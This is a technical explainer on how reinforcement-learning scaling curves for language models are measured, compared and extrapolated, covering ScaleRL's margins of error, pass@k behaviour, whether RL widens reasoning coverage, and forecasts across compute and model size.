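The margin of 0.02 comes from three identical runs of ScaleRL. Since results vary by 0.015 either way, two runs of the same recipe could differ by 0.03 by chance, so a gap of 0.02 between single runs of two recipes is weak evidence that one is better.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the values follow a normal distribution, the range of three runs is on average 1.7 times the standard deviation. A range of 0.03 then suggests a standard deviation of about 0.018 for one run and 0.025 for the difference between two. By this estimate, two recipes must differ by at least about 0.05 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

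The gain of 0.09 from FP32 is well above that threshold. The drop of 0.05 between DAPO's two limits is at the threshold, and the true threshold for DAPO may be higher, because Khatri and colleagues measured the spread on a recipe designed to be stable. The differences in A between ScaleRL and its variants are all well below the threshold. With the same total batch, A was 0.585 when they sampled 8 answers per prompt and 0.610 when they sampled 16. That difference is also well below the threshold, and they reasonably treat the curves as essentially unchanged.

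Refitting the curve to parts of a single run doesn't measure the uncertainty from the random seed, which could change the whole run. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* deletes a random half of the measurements from one run, refits the curve and repeats this 100 times. The asymptote had a standard deviation of only 1.1 per cent, which would be 0.007 for an asymptote of 0.61.

Differences in B are harder to judge. Khatri and colleagues give no general margin of error for B because its uncertainty can vary with A. To compare the variants, they fixed A at its average across all the runs and refitted B. If the midpoints are equal, reaching 90 per cent of the gain takes about 16 per cent more compute when B is 1.77 than when it is 2.01.

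Fixing A can turn a small difference in final level into an apparent difference in efficiency. If the shared value is too high for a recipe, the fitted exponent will be too low, and vice versa. For a run that starts at 0.30 with a true A of 0.65 and B of 1.7, setting A to 0.67 reduces the slope of the log-odds between the midpoint and four times the midpoint from 1.7 to about 1.4. This drop is larger than the gap between the exponents for CISPO and DAPO, and an error of 0.02 in A is within the margin. CISPO may well be more efficient, but establishing that would require repeated runs of both variants.

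### What the asymptote depends on

Khatri and colleagues state that their equation applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. Even with both fixed, the asymptote A depends on the recipe and the generation budget. Increasing that budget from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the fitted A from 0.610 to 0.645, and a larger batch also raised it. These runs used the same base model and problems, so 0.610 was not a limit on what the model could learn.

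The base model matters at least as much. With Llama 4 Scout, the asymptote was 0.710. Models of the same size can also produce quite different curves under the same recipe. Shen and colleagues, whose main experiments use chess, took a language model with 1 billion parameters at several points of its pretraining on mathematical text, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and trained each version with RL. The versions with more pretraining scored higher at the same RL compute and improved faster, though the runs don't give an asymptote for each version.

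A also applies only to the problems used to measure it. The run on mathematics and code had an asymptote of 0.595 for one subject and 0.615 for the other, but comparing them doesn't show which subject the model was better at, because the problems differ in difficulty. Outside the training subject, whether performance improves or worsens can depend on the base model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks in other subjects one model improved while the other got worse.

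Almost all of ScaleRL's ablations use one model and one collection of mathematics problems. Interconnects says replication on different data is essential and notes that the study offers no guidance on choosing a base model. It considers such curves most useful for comparing design choices on a given model. A developer can make these comparisons without treating A as a property of the algorithm, provided that every recipe uses the same model, problems and generation budget.

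## How the choice of performance measure changes the curve

Two developers can plot the same RL run and get curves of different shapes because they measure performance differently. Six measures are common:

| Measure | What raises it | Where it flattens |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Correct answers to the problems used in training | When the model has mastered those problems |
| Pass rate on held-out prompts | Correct answers to unseen problems from the same source | At 1, or lower if some problems stay out of reach |
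| Benchmark score | Correct answers to a public test, usually from another source | At a level set by the difficulty of that test |
| pass@k | Problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts | On each problem, once its pass rate is well above 1/k |
| Error rate on a logarithmic axis | Cutting the remaining errors by a constant factor | At the share of answers that stay wrong |
| Log-odds | Multiplying the ratio of right to wrong answers | Only where the pass rate itself stops changing |

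Training reward needs no separate evaluation, because the checker already scores every rollout, but it is hard to compare between runs. With rewards of +1 and −1, the mean reward is 2p − 1 for a pass rate of p, so the same progress looks twice as large as with rewards of 1 and 0. Cheng, Huang and colleagues rewarded code by the fraction of ten tests it passed, so a program that passed nine received 0.9, although it would fail a benchmark that requires all of them. The mean reward also depends on which problems are used for training, so it falls when ScaleRL removes easy problems, even though the model hasn't got worse.

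Some researchers plot the error rate, 1 minus the pass rate, and label it "test loss". On a linear axis, this is the pass-rate curve upside down. On a logarithmic axis, a drop in errors from 20 to 10 per cent takes up as much height as a drop from 2 to 1 per cent, so progress near a perfect score is easy to see. Early progress almost disappears, since a tenfold rise in the pass rate from 0.02 to 0.20 only reduces the error rate from 0.98 to 0.80. If log error falls in a straight line against log compute, the pass rate follows a power law with an asymptote of 1, so a run that levels off below 1 will bend away from the line.

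Log-odds stretch both ends of the pass-rate scale, much as Elo ratings and intrinsic performance even out the progress of game-playing agents. They also amplify noise there. With 480 answers, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.09 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.33 at a pass rate of 0.02. If no answer is correct, the estimate is minus infinity. Log-odds are therefore more useful for comparing runs with many measurements than for detecting the first successes on hard problems.

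### How pass@k bends the curve

If a problem has a pass rate of p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this formula to a single problem as its pass rate rises during training:

| pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | Log-odds of pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.99 | −3.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.00 | −2.9 |
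| 0.10 | 0.81 | 1.00 | −2.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.97 | 1.00 | −1.4 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

Over the first four rows, pass@1 rises by 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, so it seems to speed up. Pass@16 rises by 0.28, 0.25 and 0.16, so it seems to slow down, and pass@256 is flat from the start. The log-odds rise in fairly even steps. A developer who saw only pass@16 would think training was nearly finished, although four out of five answers were still wrong.

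If a problem has pass rate p, the slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 16, raising p by one percentage point adds about 12 points of pass@16 when p is near 0.02, but only about half a point when p is near 0.20. Changes in pass@k therefore depend mainly on problems with a pass rate around 1/k or below, and this applies to the pass@16 curve that Meta plotted for Muse Spark.

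On a benchmark, pass@k depends on how successes are spread over the problems, so the average pass rate alone doesn't determine it. If every problem has a pass rate of 0.20, pass@16 is 0.97. If the model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, the average pass rate and pass@16 are both 0.20.

Pass@1 and pass@16 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has pass rates of 0.05 and 0.50 on two problems before RL, and 0 and 0.90 afterwards. Average pass@1 rises from 0.28 to 0.45, while average pass@16 falls from 0.78 to 0.50.

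Researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of answers. Putting the observed pass rate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. The standard estimator avoids this by asking how often a random choice of k answers from the n sampled would contain no correct one. If c of the n answers are correct, it is

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k)

If 4 of 64 sampled answers are correct, the unbiased estimate of pass@16 is 0.69, whereas the simple formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, with c correct answers out of n, gives 0.64. When k equals n, the unbiased estimate for each problem is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky answer can change it from 0 to 1.

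### One run with rising, flat and falling curves

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH collection of competition problems. (RLVR stands for RL with verifiable rewards.) They sampled 8 answers per problem and went through the collection 20 times. The table compares the model after the fifth pass and after the last:

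| Measure | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on training problems | 68.7% | 77.1% |
| Pass rate on MATH-500, test problems from the same collection | About 72% | About 72% |
| pass@1 on two other mathematics benchmarks | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| pass@256 on the same two benchmarks | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Over the last 15 passes, the held-out pass rate barely improved and pass@256 fell, but a developer who plotted only training reward would conclude that those passes were worthwhile. The measures diverged partly because the model increasingly trained on problems it could already solve. The share of training problems that it answered correctly at least 7 times out of 8 rose from 16 to 64 per cent over the run. More training on these problems can still raise the training reward slightly but teaches the model little that helps on other problems.

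### Sampling error on small benchmarks

The two AIME exams of a given year have 30 problems in total. If a model answers each problem once and has a 50 per cent chance on each, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 13 points, nearly as large as the 15 points that a tenfold increase in compute adds on OpenAI's AIME plots. A slope estimated from a single pass at each of two compute levels is therefore very imprecise.

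The nine-point standard error is the largest possible for a 50 per cent score. It falls to 5.5 points if the model has a 90 per cent chance of solving each problem in one half of the test and a 10 per cent chance for each problem in the other half. Sampling more answers per problem also reduces the error. Cheng, Huang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per AIME problem, which reduces the nine points to 1.6.

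Sampling more answers to each problem doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 problems. The same Qwen model, after RL on mathematics and code, scored 46.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and 31.4 per cent on AIME 2025. This matters to a developer who wants to use the curve to predict performance on another exam, but it doesn't affect a comparison of checkpoints on one exam, since they are all tested on the same problems.

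### Whether RL widens what a model can solve

Many researchers use pass@k with a large k to estimate how many problems a model can solve at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell steadily.

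Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model find correct answers more often but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. The starting models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though this test used only two AIME problems.

A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right number after faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. However, Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite work by Wen and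 colleagues in which counting only answers with correct reasoning can change the comparison.

The effect of longer training is also disputed. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with much longer RL would overtake the starting model. Khatri and colleagues describe one such attempt, ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the starting model.

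Chen and colleagues argue that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. If 1 of 8 sampled answers is correct, the estimated pass rate is 1/8 and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower its chances elsewhere. When they tracked individual problems, some that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others were lost. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among the 8, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. (This rules out GRPO, which learns nothing from zero-variance prompts.)

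The training experiment is the stronger evidence because it changes one thing and reverses the result. The calculation with 1/8 overstates the case, because a hard problem can produce one correct answer by luck. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.002 has a 1.6 per cent chance of producing a correct answer in 8 attempts, yet its pass@256 is only 0.40. It therefore has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts, so sampling the starting model again would solve some of the "unsolvable" problems.

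Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in their study of October 2026, sampled 1,024 answers per problem before and after RL on mathematics. The results for their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model are as follows:

| Benchmark | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@1024 before | pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
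| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The model was trained on mathematics. Its pass@1 rose on all six benchmarks, but its pass@1024 fell on three of them, including two of the three mathematics benchmarks. Pass@1024 rose most on BoxNet, a task of planning how to move coloured boxes to their targets, at which the model had rarely succeeded before training. The result also depends on the choice of k, since at k = 64 the trained model was ahead on every benchmark except GPQA-Diamond.

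Some of these differences mean little. The AIME 2024 result comes from two lost problems and the AIME 2025 result from two gained ones. For three of these four problems, the successful model had only one to three correct answers out of 1,024. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would give about one correct answer in 1,024 attempts and a pass@1024 of 64 per cent. GPQA-Diamond offers four choices per question, so blind guessing would reach 99 per cent within 16 attempts, and a pass@1024 of 100 per cent is no evidence that the model can work out every answer.

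Individual planning and programming problems give much better evidence, because guessing hardly ever solves them. A Gemma model failed one BoxNet problem in all 1,024 attempts before RL and solved it 749 times afterwards. The Qwen model solved one CodeContests problem 375 times before RL on mathematics and code, but never afterwards, because every program it wrote was too slow. Across the 377 CodeContests problems, the Qwen model gained 12 and lost 22 after that training, although its pass@1 rose from 19.7 to 31.6 per cent. The changes on the two individual problems are too large to be explained by chance, so RL can both add to and remove from the set of problems that a model solves within 1,024 attempts.

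This doesn't settle whether RL creates new abilities. A problem with no correct answer in 1,024 attempts could still have a pass rate of up to about 0.29 per cent (the 95 per cent upper bound), so RL may have amplified a method the model already used very rarely. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that, in their model of strategy choice, changing the probabilities of existing strategies is enough to raise or lower pass@k, which measures how many problems a model solves within k attempts. Pass@k therefore can't show whether the method was new.

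Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained a small network to classify images, made some classes rare in its pretraining and then applied GRPO. RL on the rare classes first raised pass@k, then lowered it as the network forgot the common classes. They suggest that RL widens coverage in subjects where a language model starts out weak, because it has little to forget, and narrows it in subjects the model already knows well. The BoxNet and MATH-500 results fit this account, but image classification is very different from multi-step reasoning.

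The sigmoid, the power law and the log-linear curve each move in only one direction, so none of them can fit a curve that rises and then falls. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends a more direct check, reporting how many problems the starting model solved but the trained model did not. The paper tests its own method on only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, but this count is easy to make for any model.

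### Validation curves and benchmark curves

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to performance on held-out problems because their runs go through the training set several times, so training reward could rise partly through memorization. They also doubt that benchmarks are the right measure for studying predictable scaling, and point out that pretraining researchers likewise fit their laws to held-out data from the training distribution.

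Held-out problems match the training problems in difficulty and style, so the pass rate on them is close to the quantity that RL is raising. The sampling error is at most 0.4 points, which makes small changes in the curve visible. But the fitted curve applies only to problems of that kind.

Khatri and colleagues found that batch size affected the held-out pass rate and benchmark scores differently. In runs with small batches, benchmark scores stopped improving early while the held-out pass rate kept rising. Larger batches avoided this. Early in training, the held-out pass rate was higher with small batches, but the run with a batch size of 2,048 had much better benchmark results than the run with 768 at every stage. A developer who picked the batch size from early held-out pass rates would therefore have chosen the worse setting for the benchmarks.

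If a benchmark score stalls while the validation score keeps rising, the model may be improving only at problems like those in its training set, or the stall may be noise. Sampling more answers per benchmark problem helps distinguish the two. At 50 per cent accuracy, reducing the sampling error on AIME to 1 point takes about 84 answers per problem, or 2,520 in all, less than a sixth of the 16,000 answers in one ScaleRL validation. If the benchmark score is still flat with the extra samples, the validation curve no longer predicts it, and continuing the run makes sense only if the developer cares about problems like those in the training set.

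Khatri and colleagues found that validation and benchmark performance were correlated overall. Larger batches, longer generation budgets, larger models and fewer answers cut off at the length limit all seemed to improve benchmark performance. They leave for future work a full study of how well the gains carry over to other problems.

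## Predicting a large run from a small one

A developer may want to predict the rest of a run from its beginning, the results of a larger model from those of smaller ones, or which of two recipes will be ahead at full scale. A method that succeeds at one of these may fail at the others. A sigmoid that accurately forecasts the second half of a run can't predict a bigger model's results, because its formula doesn't include model size. Sigmoid forecasts help in choosing between two recipes only if they are reliable for both.

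### The rest of a run from its beginning

Khatri and colleagues made forecasts of this kind at several scales. For their 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and followed the run to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token), they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and followed the run to 45,000. For the variants of ScaleRL with one setting switched back, and for the three repeats of the full recipe, they fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked the forecast at 16,000. In every case, the later measurements stayed close to the extended curve.

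How demanding these tests were depends on how much of the gain remained when the fit ended. The fitted sigmoids give the answer.

| Run | Gain made by the end of the fit | Gain made by the check | Gain in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, 50,000 to 100,000 hours | 93% | 98% | 5% |
| Scout, 16,000 to 45,000 hours | 90% | 98% | 8% |
| 8B model, standard ScaleRL, 8,000 to 16,000 hours | 90% | 97% | 7% |

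The 8B model's total gain can't exceed its asymptote of 0.645, so the curve forecast a rise of at most 0.03 over the last 50,000 hours. A developer who guessed that the pass rate wouldn't change would have been wrong by no more than that. The test is better evidence against a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale. According to the fitted curve, the model made 13 per cent of its gain between 25,000 and 50,000 hours. A line through those two points would have added another 13 per cent by 100,000 hours, whereas the curve added 5 per cent.

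The run with a 32,000-token generation budget may have been a harder test. Khatri and colleagues fitted its curve to the first half of its planned compute, and its midpoint came late, at 11,272 hours. If the run lasted 30,000 hours, the shortest length they give for their larger runs, the model had made 63 per cent of its gain when the fit ended and made another 23 per cent before the forecast was checked. They report that the extrapolation correctly forecast this run's higher final pass rate.

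All these forecasts assume that training stays stable. Khatri and colleagues extended only the recipes that had proved stable, so their checks provide little evidence about the others. Their baseline broke down after about 3,500 hours, when more than 10 per cent of answers were hitting the length limit. A better clipping limit postponed the breakdown to about 5,000 hours, FP32 logits to about 6,000 and the CISPO loss to about 7,000. A sigmoid can only rise or level off, so one fitted to data from before the breakdown would not predict it. Developers need to watch for it separately, and Khatri and colleagues recommend tracking the share of answers cut off at the length limit.

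### A test on public benchmarks

Khatri and colleagues checked their forecasts on held-out problems from the training collection. In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried a harder test, forecasting scores on public benchmarks, including some in subjects the model had not trained on. They fitted a sigmoid and a log-linear curve to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen runs, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code, then extended both curves to step 350. That is 1.75 times as many steps but nearly twice as many GPU-hours, because the answers grew longer, which slowed each step.

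The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its scores better on MATH-500, AIME and the planning benchmark ACPBench, while the line increasingly overestimated them. For both runs, the forecasts were more reliable on mathematics than on coding and planning.

Calculating each curve's score at step 350 shows how strongly this favours either one. The forecasts below use the coefficients that Cheng, Huang and colleagues published for compute measured in steps. All scores are in per cent.

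| Benchmark | Mathematics run, sigmoid | Mathematics run, line | Mixed run, sigmoid | Mixed run, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 89.4 | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 54.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.8 | 28.7 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 36.8 | 35.6 | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 70.9 | 69.1 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Average | 51.9 | 52.2 | 56.1 | 59.9 |

For the mathematics run, the two averages are only 0.3 points apart, so the better match with the line is weak evidence for it. The curves differ more on single benchmarks, but even on AIME 2024 the gap is only 2.2 points, with a sampling error of up to 1.6. The mixed run is much more informative because its forecasts differ by almost 4 points on average and by more than 9 on AIME 2024. A developer who relied on the line would have expected large gains that didn't come.

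The developer could not have avoided this by choosing the closer-fitting curve. Up to step 200, with compute measured in GPU-hours, the line fitted the mixed run slightly better than the sigmoid on both AIME 2025 and ACPBench, but the run then levelled off. Until researchers know what makes a run level off, it is safer to calculate both forecasts and treat the gap between them as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

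Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute the poorer coding and planning forecasts to noise in RL training. This noise matters more on LiveCodeBench because the gain was small. Over 200 steps, the mathematics run raised the score from 29.4 to 35.3 per cent, so a chance movement of 2 points is about a third of the improvement. The gains on ACPBench were larger, but the model gave only one answer to each problem, always choosing the most probable next token, so the score was not smoothed by averaging over several answers. The average score across the five benchmarks was steadier than the scores on some of them, so a good forecast of the average does not guarantee a good forecast for any particular benchmark.

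### A larger model from smaller ones

The curve fitted to the 8B model could not be used to predict Scout's performance. Scout surpassed the 8B model with a sixth of the RL compute, and Khatri and colleagues had to fit a new curve to it. They describe a law that covers model size, pretraining compute and RL data as a natural next step.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, propose a law that includes model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO. They repeated each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 held-out problems. The law describes the error rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

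log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max/(1 + N_0/N)

C is RL compute in FLOP and N is the number of parameters. For each model size, E(N) sets the height of the line, and k(N), called learning efficiency, sets how fast errors fall. Multiplying compute by 10 multiplies the error rate by 10^−k. With k = 0.068, for example, an error rate of 0.60 drops to 0.51.

According to the second equation, efficiency rises with model size towards a limit, K_max. A model with N_0 parameters reaches half that limit. Doubling a model's size nearly doubles its efficiency when the model is much smaller than N_0, but has little effect when it is much larger. Tan and colleagues found that efficiency began to rise more slowly after 32 billion parameters.

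When fitted to the models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the law closely predicted the measured efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model. This held for both the base models, which had only been pretrained, and the instruct models, which had also been trained to follow instructions. It is the most direct test so far of whether results from small models can be used to predict how a larger one responds to RL.

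The law gives the rate at which a larger model's errors will fall but not their level, because it has a formula for k(N) but none for E(N). A developer could fill the gap by measuring the larger model early in its own run. The forecast would then rely partly on early results from the run it predicts.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version under the same title, with models only up to 14 billion parameters. Its results show how much such a forecast depends on the largest models in the fit. The table gives the slopes against the number of training problems, for which the law has the same form.

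| Parameters | Slope for the base model | Slope for the instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.0070 | 0.0054 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.0268 | 0.0065 |
| 3 billion | 0.0181 | 0.0164 |
| 7 billion | 0.0409 | 0.0469 |
| 14 billion | 0.0739 | 0.0504 |

The base model with 1.5 billion parameters had a steeper slope than the one with 3 billion, which a steadily rising formula can't reproduce. The limit K_max is also very uncertain without larger models. Rearranging the formula gives

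1/k = 1/K_max + (N_0/K_max) × (1/N)

so two model sizes are enough to calculate it. The 7B and 14B slopes imply a limit of about 0.38 for the base models and 0.055 for the instruct models, a sevenfold difference. The 32-billion-parameter models were therefore probably essential to the 72B forecast, because they were the first to show efficiency levelling off.

Adding the larger models also changed the practical advice. In the 2025 version, the larger model did better at every compute budget, and Tan and colleagues saw no trade-off between model size and length of training, though they warned that this might not continue. In the 2026 version, the 32B model starts out ahead of the 72B model at equal compute because it completes more training steps. A developer with a small compute budget who had extrapolated the earlier result would have chosen the 72B model, even though the 32B model does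 better at that budget.

Tan and colleagues then fitted the law to four Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with an R² above 0.99. They conclude that the optimisation process, not the base model's architecture, governs how RL scales. The evidence is too thin for so broad a claim. Each model has its own E(N), so the formula for k(N) only has to match four slopes, with two free parameters. If they calculated R² over all the models together, most of the variation would come from differences in level between models, which the separate values of E(N) absorb. The levels also differed between the two families, with the largest Llama model reaching about 50 per cent on the held-out problems and the largest Qwen model about 59.

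The law also has no asymptote below a perfect score. Tan and colleagues describe the constant slope as a feature of the period of rapid improvement. The law would fail on a run like the one Khatri and colleagues trained for 100,000 hours, which levelled off with about a third of the answers still wrong. A developer could reasonably use the law to compare how quickly two model sizes will improve, but not to predict where their scores will level off.

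### Which recipe will be ahead

A recipe that leads early in training can fall behind later, because two sigmoids with different asymptotes and midpoints may cross. Khatri and colleagues found that in many of their comparisons the better option improved both the asymptote and the efficiency. In such cases, a short trial usually picks the right one. A reversal is more likely when a setting slows early progress but raises the final level.

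Longer answers and larger batches are settings of that kind. The values in the table come from the fitted parameters for three ScaleRL runs on the 8B model, with an assumed starting pass rate of 0.30 for each.

| Setting | Fitted A | 4,000 hours | 16,000 hours | 64,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 0.518 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| Generation budget of 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 0.343 | 0.528 | 0.633 |
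| Batch size of 2,048 | 0.645 | 0.353 | 0.527 | 0.629 |

On these curves, the standard recipe is far ahead at 4,000 hours and still ahead at 16,000, although it has the lowest asymptote. The other two overtake it at around 35,000 to 38,000 hours. If the runs started at 0.50 instead, they would overtake it at about 20,000 hours. Khatri and colleagues give parameters for seven runs of this model on mathematics alone. With either starting point, the two runs with the highest asymptotes have the lowest pass rates at 4,000 hours.

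In these runs, a trial of 4,000 or even 16,000 hours can favour the wrong setting by a wide margin. The runs can't be used to estimate how often rankings reverse in general, because Khatri and colleagues chose them to study settings that change the amount of compute per step, and some of the differences in asymptote could be due to chance.

Fitting a curve helps only if the slower run is long enough. The two slower runs have midpoints near 11,000 hours, and data from before the midpoint can't determine an asymptote. A developer would therefore have to train these recipes well beyond 11,000 hours to predict the reversal from the curves. That is still earlier than the crossing if the runs start from 0.30, but it is far longer than the trials of 3,500 to 4,000 hours in which Khatri and colleagues chose most of ScaleRL's settings.

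A ranking of recipes can also fail on a larger model because one of them becomes unstable. On the 8B model, the GSPO and CISPO losses reached similar pass rates, so they would have looked almost equal in a comparison of fitted asymptotes. Several GSPO runs on that model diverged partway through training, but Khatri and colleagues could rescue them by restarting from an earlier checkpoint. On Scout, the larger model, the instability returned after each restart. The team looked for a bug in their implementation and found none.

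Poor tuning can also produce false rankings, and the best evidence on it comes from pretraining. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. No law was visible with 4 randomly chosen training configurations at each model size, and the points were still too noisy for a reliable fit with 16. The law was clear but imprecise with 64 configurations, and accurate only with 256.

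Small models needed this much searching because few configurations suited them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of prediction loss) of the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random configurations therefore has a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one that good for the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger one. If the researcher compares two designs at the small size with so few attempts, the winner may simply have had luckier settings, and the ranking may change at a larger size even though neither design scales better.

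Even with thorough tuning, small errors in the fit grow as researchers extrapolate it. *Small-Scale Experiments* therefore recommends using small models to understand how a design behaves as it grows, not only to forecast its exact loss. Its case study tested where to place the normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a steady range. Placing them before the main computation in each block worked increasingly well, relative to the alternatives, as models grew.

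The study doesn't count reversals, and its percentages may not apply to RL, but the problem clearly does. In the ScaleRL experiments, a tiny change in DAPO's clipping limit moved the fitted asymptote by more than 0.035, the gap between the standard recipe and the two slower runs in the table. If a developer tunes one recipe carefully and leaves another at its published settings, any difference between the results may therefore come from the tuning rather than the recipes.

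### How far the forecasts reach

The extrapolation factor shows how far beyond its data each forecast went. The table includes the pretraining study for comparison.

| Forecast | Largest scale in the fit | Scale of the check | Extrapolation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B model | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 |
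| Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL variants | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours | 2 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, two Qwen runs | 200 steps | 350 steps | 1.75 in steps, nearly 2 in GPU-hours |
| Tan and colleagues, efficiency of the 72B model | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | 2.25 in model size |
| *Small-Scale Experiments*, pretraining loss | 34 million parameters | 268 million parameters | 7.9 in model size |

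An increase in model size isn't directly comparable to the same increase in compute, because a larger model also needs more compute to train on each token. But none of the RL forecasts for language models goes beyond a factor of 3, whereas Zheng and colleagues tested their laws for game-playing agents at 10 and 100 times the compute used to fit them. A developer planning a tenfold increase in RL compute for a language model therefore has no comparable test to rely on.

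Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, objects that fits like ScaleRL's are unlike pretraining scaling laws. A developer can fit a pretraining law to many small models, then use it to choose the size of a large model and the amount of data to train it on. A developer can fit a ScaleRL curve only after choosing the model and data and training with them for a good part of the planned time, which is too late for the curve to help with the choice of base model.

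The objection is correct, and Khatri and colleagues accept much of it. They write that, unlike in pretraining, their main goal is to find which design choices scale reliably rather than predict how one fixed recipe will perform. They also say that highly robust fits would need hundreds or thousands of measurements, far more than even their longest run supplied. The law from Tan and colleagues is closer to the pretraining kind because it connects models of different sizes, but it has passed only one test on a larger model, which tested its slope.

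A curve can be useful for comparing recipes on one model even if it doesn't work for others. Each ScaleRL variant used 16,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the longest run, so Khatri and colleagues could test six variants with about as much compute as one full-scale run. The saving is smaller if a developer has to repeat the whole search for every new model. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, of which the longest run accounted for at most a quarter.

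A forecast over a factor of 2 in compute can also help a developer decide when to stop training. At 50,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curve for the 8B model implied that doubling the compute would add no more than 3 percentage points. The additional 50,000 hours would have been enough to run three more variants of the recipe, or to train Scout for as long as Khatri and colleagues did. Their Scout run ended at a higher pass rate than the 8B model reached in 100,000 GPU-hours.

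## Why some long runs level off and others keep improving

The number of training steps doesn't determine when an RL run stops improving. Khatri and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, and by the end its pass rate had almost stopped rising. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model stalled after 3,000 steps, whereas Microsoft AI reports steady gains over many thousands of steps. A run can level off because its recipe has reached its limit, but other causes are also common, and each needs a different remedy.

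| Cause | What an observer sees | What can restart progress |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the recipe | The held-out pass rate flattens while training stays stable and many prompts still give mixed results | A larger batch, a longer generation budget or a better base model |
| Too few useful prompts | A growing share of prompts where all answers are right or all are wrong | New problems, or more answers per prompt |
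| Instability | The pass rate stalls or drops, often after a rise in truncated answers or in the gap between generator and trainer probabilities | A fix to the loss or the numerics, then a restart from a healthy model |
| Saturated measure | One benchmark flattens near its maximum while harder ones keep rising | A harder test |

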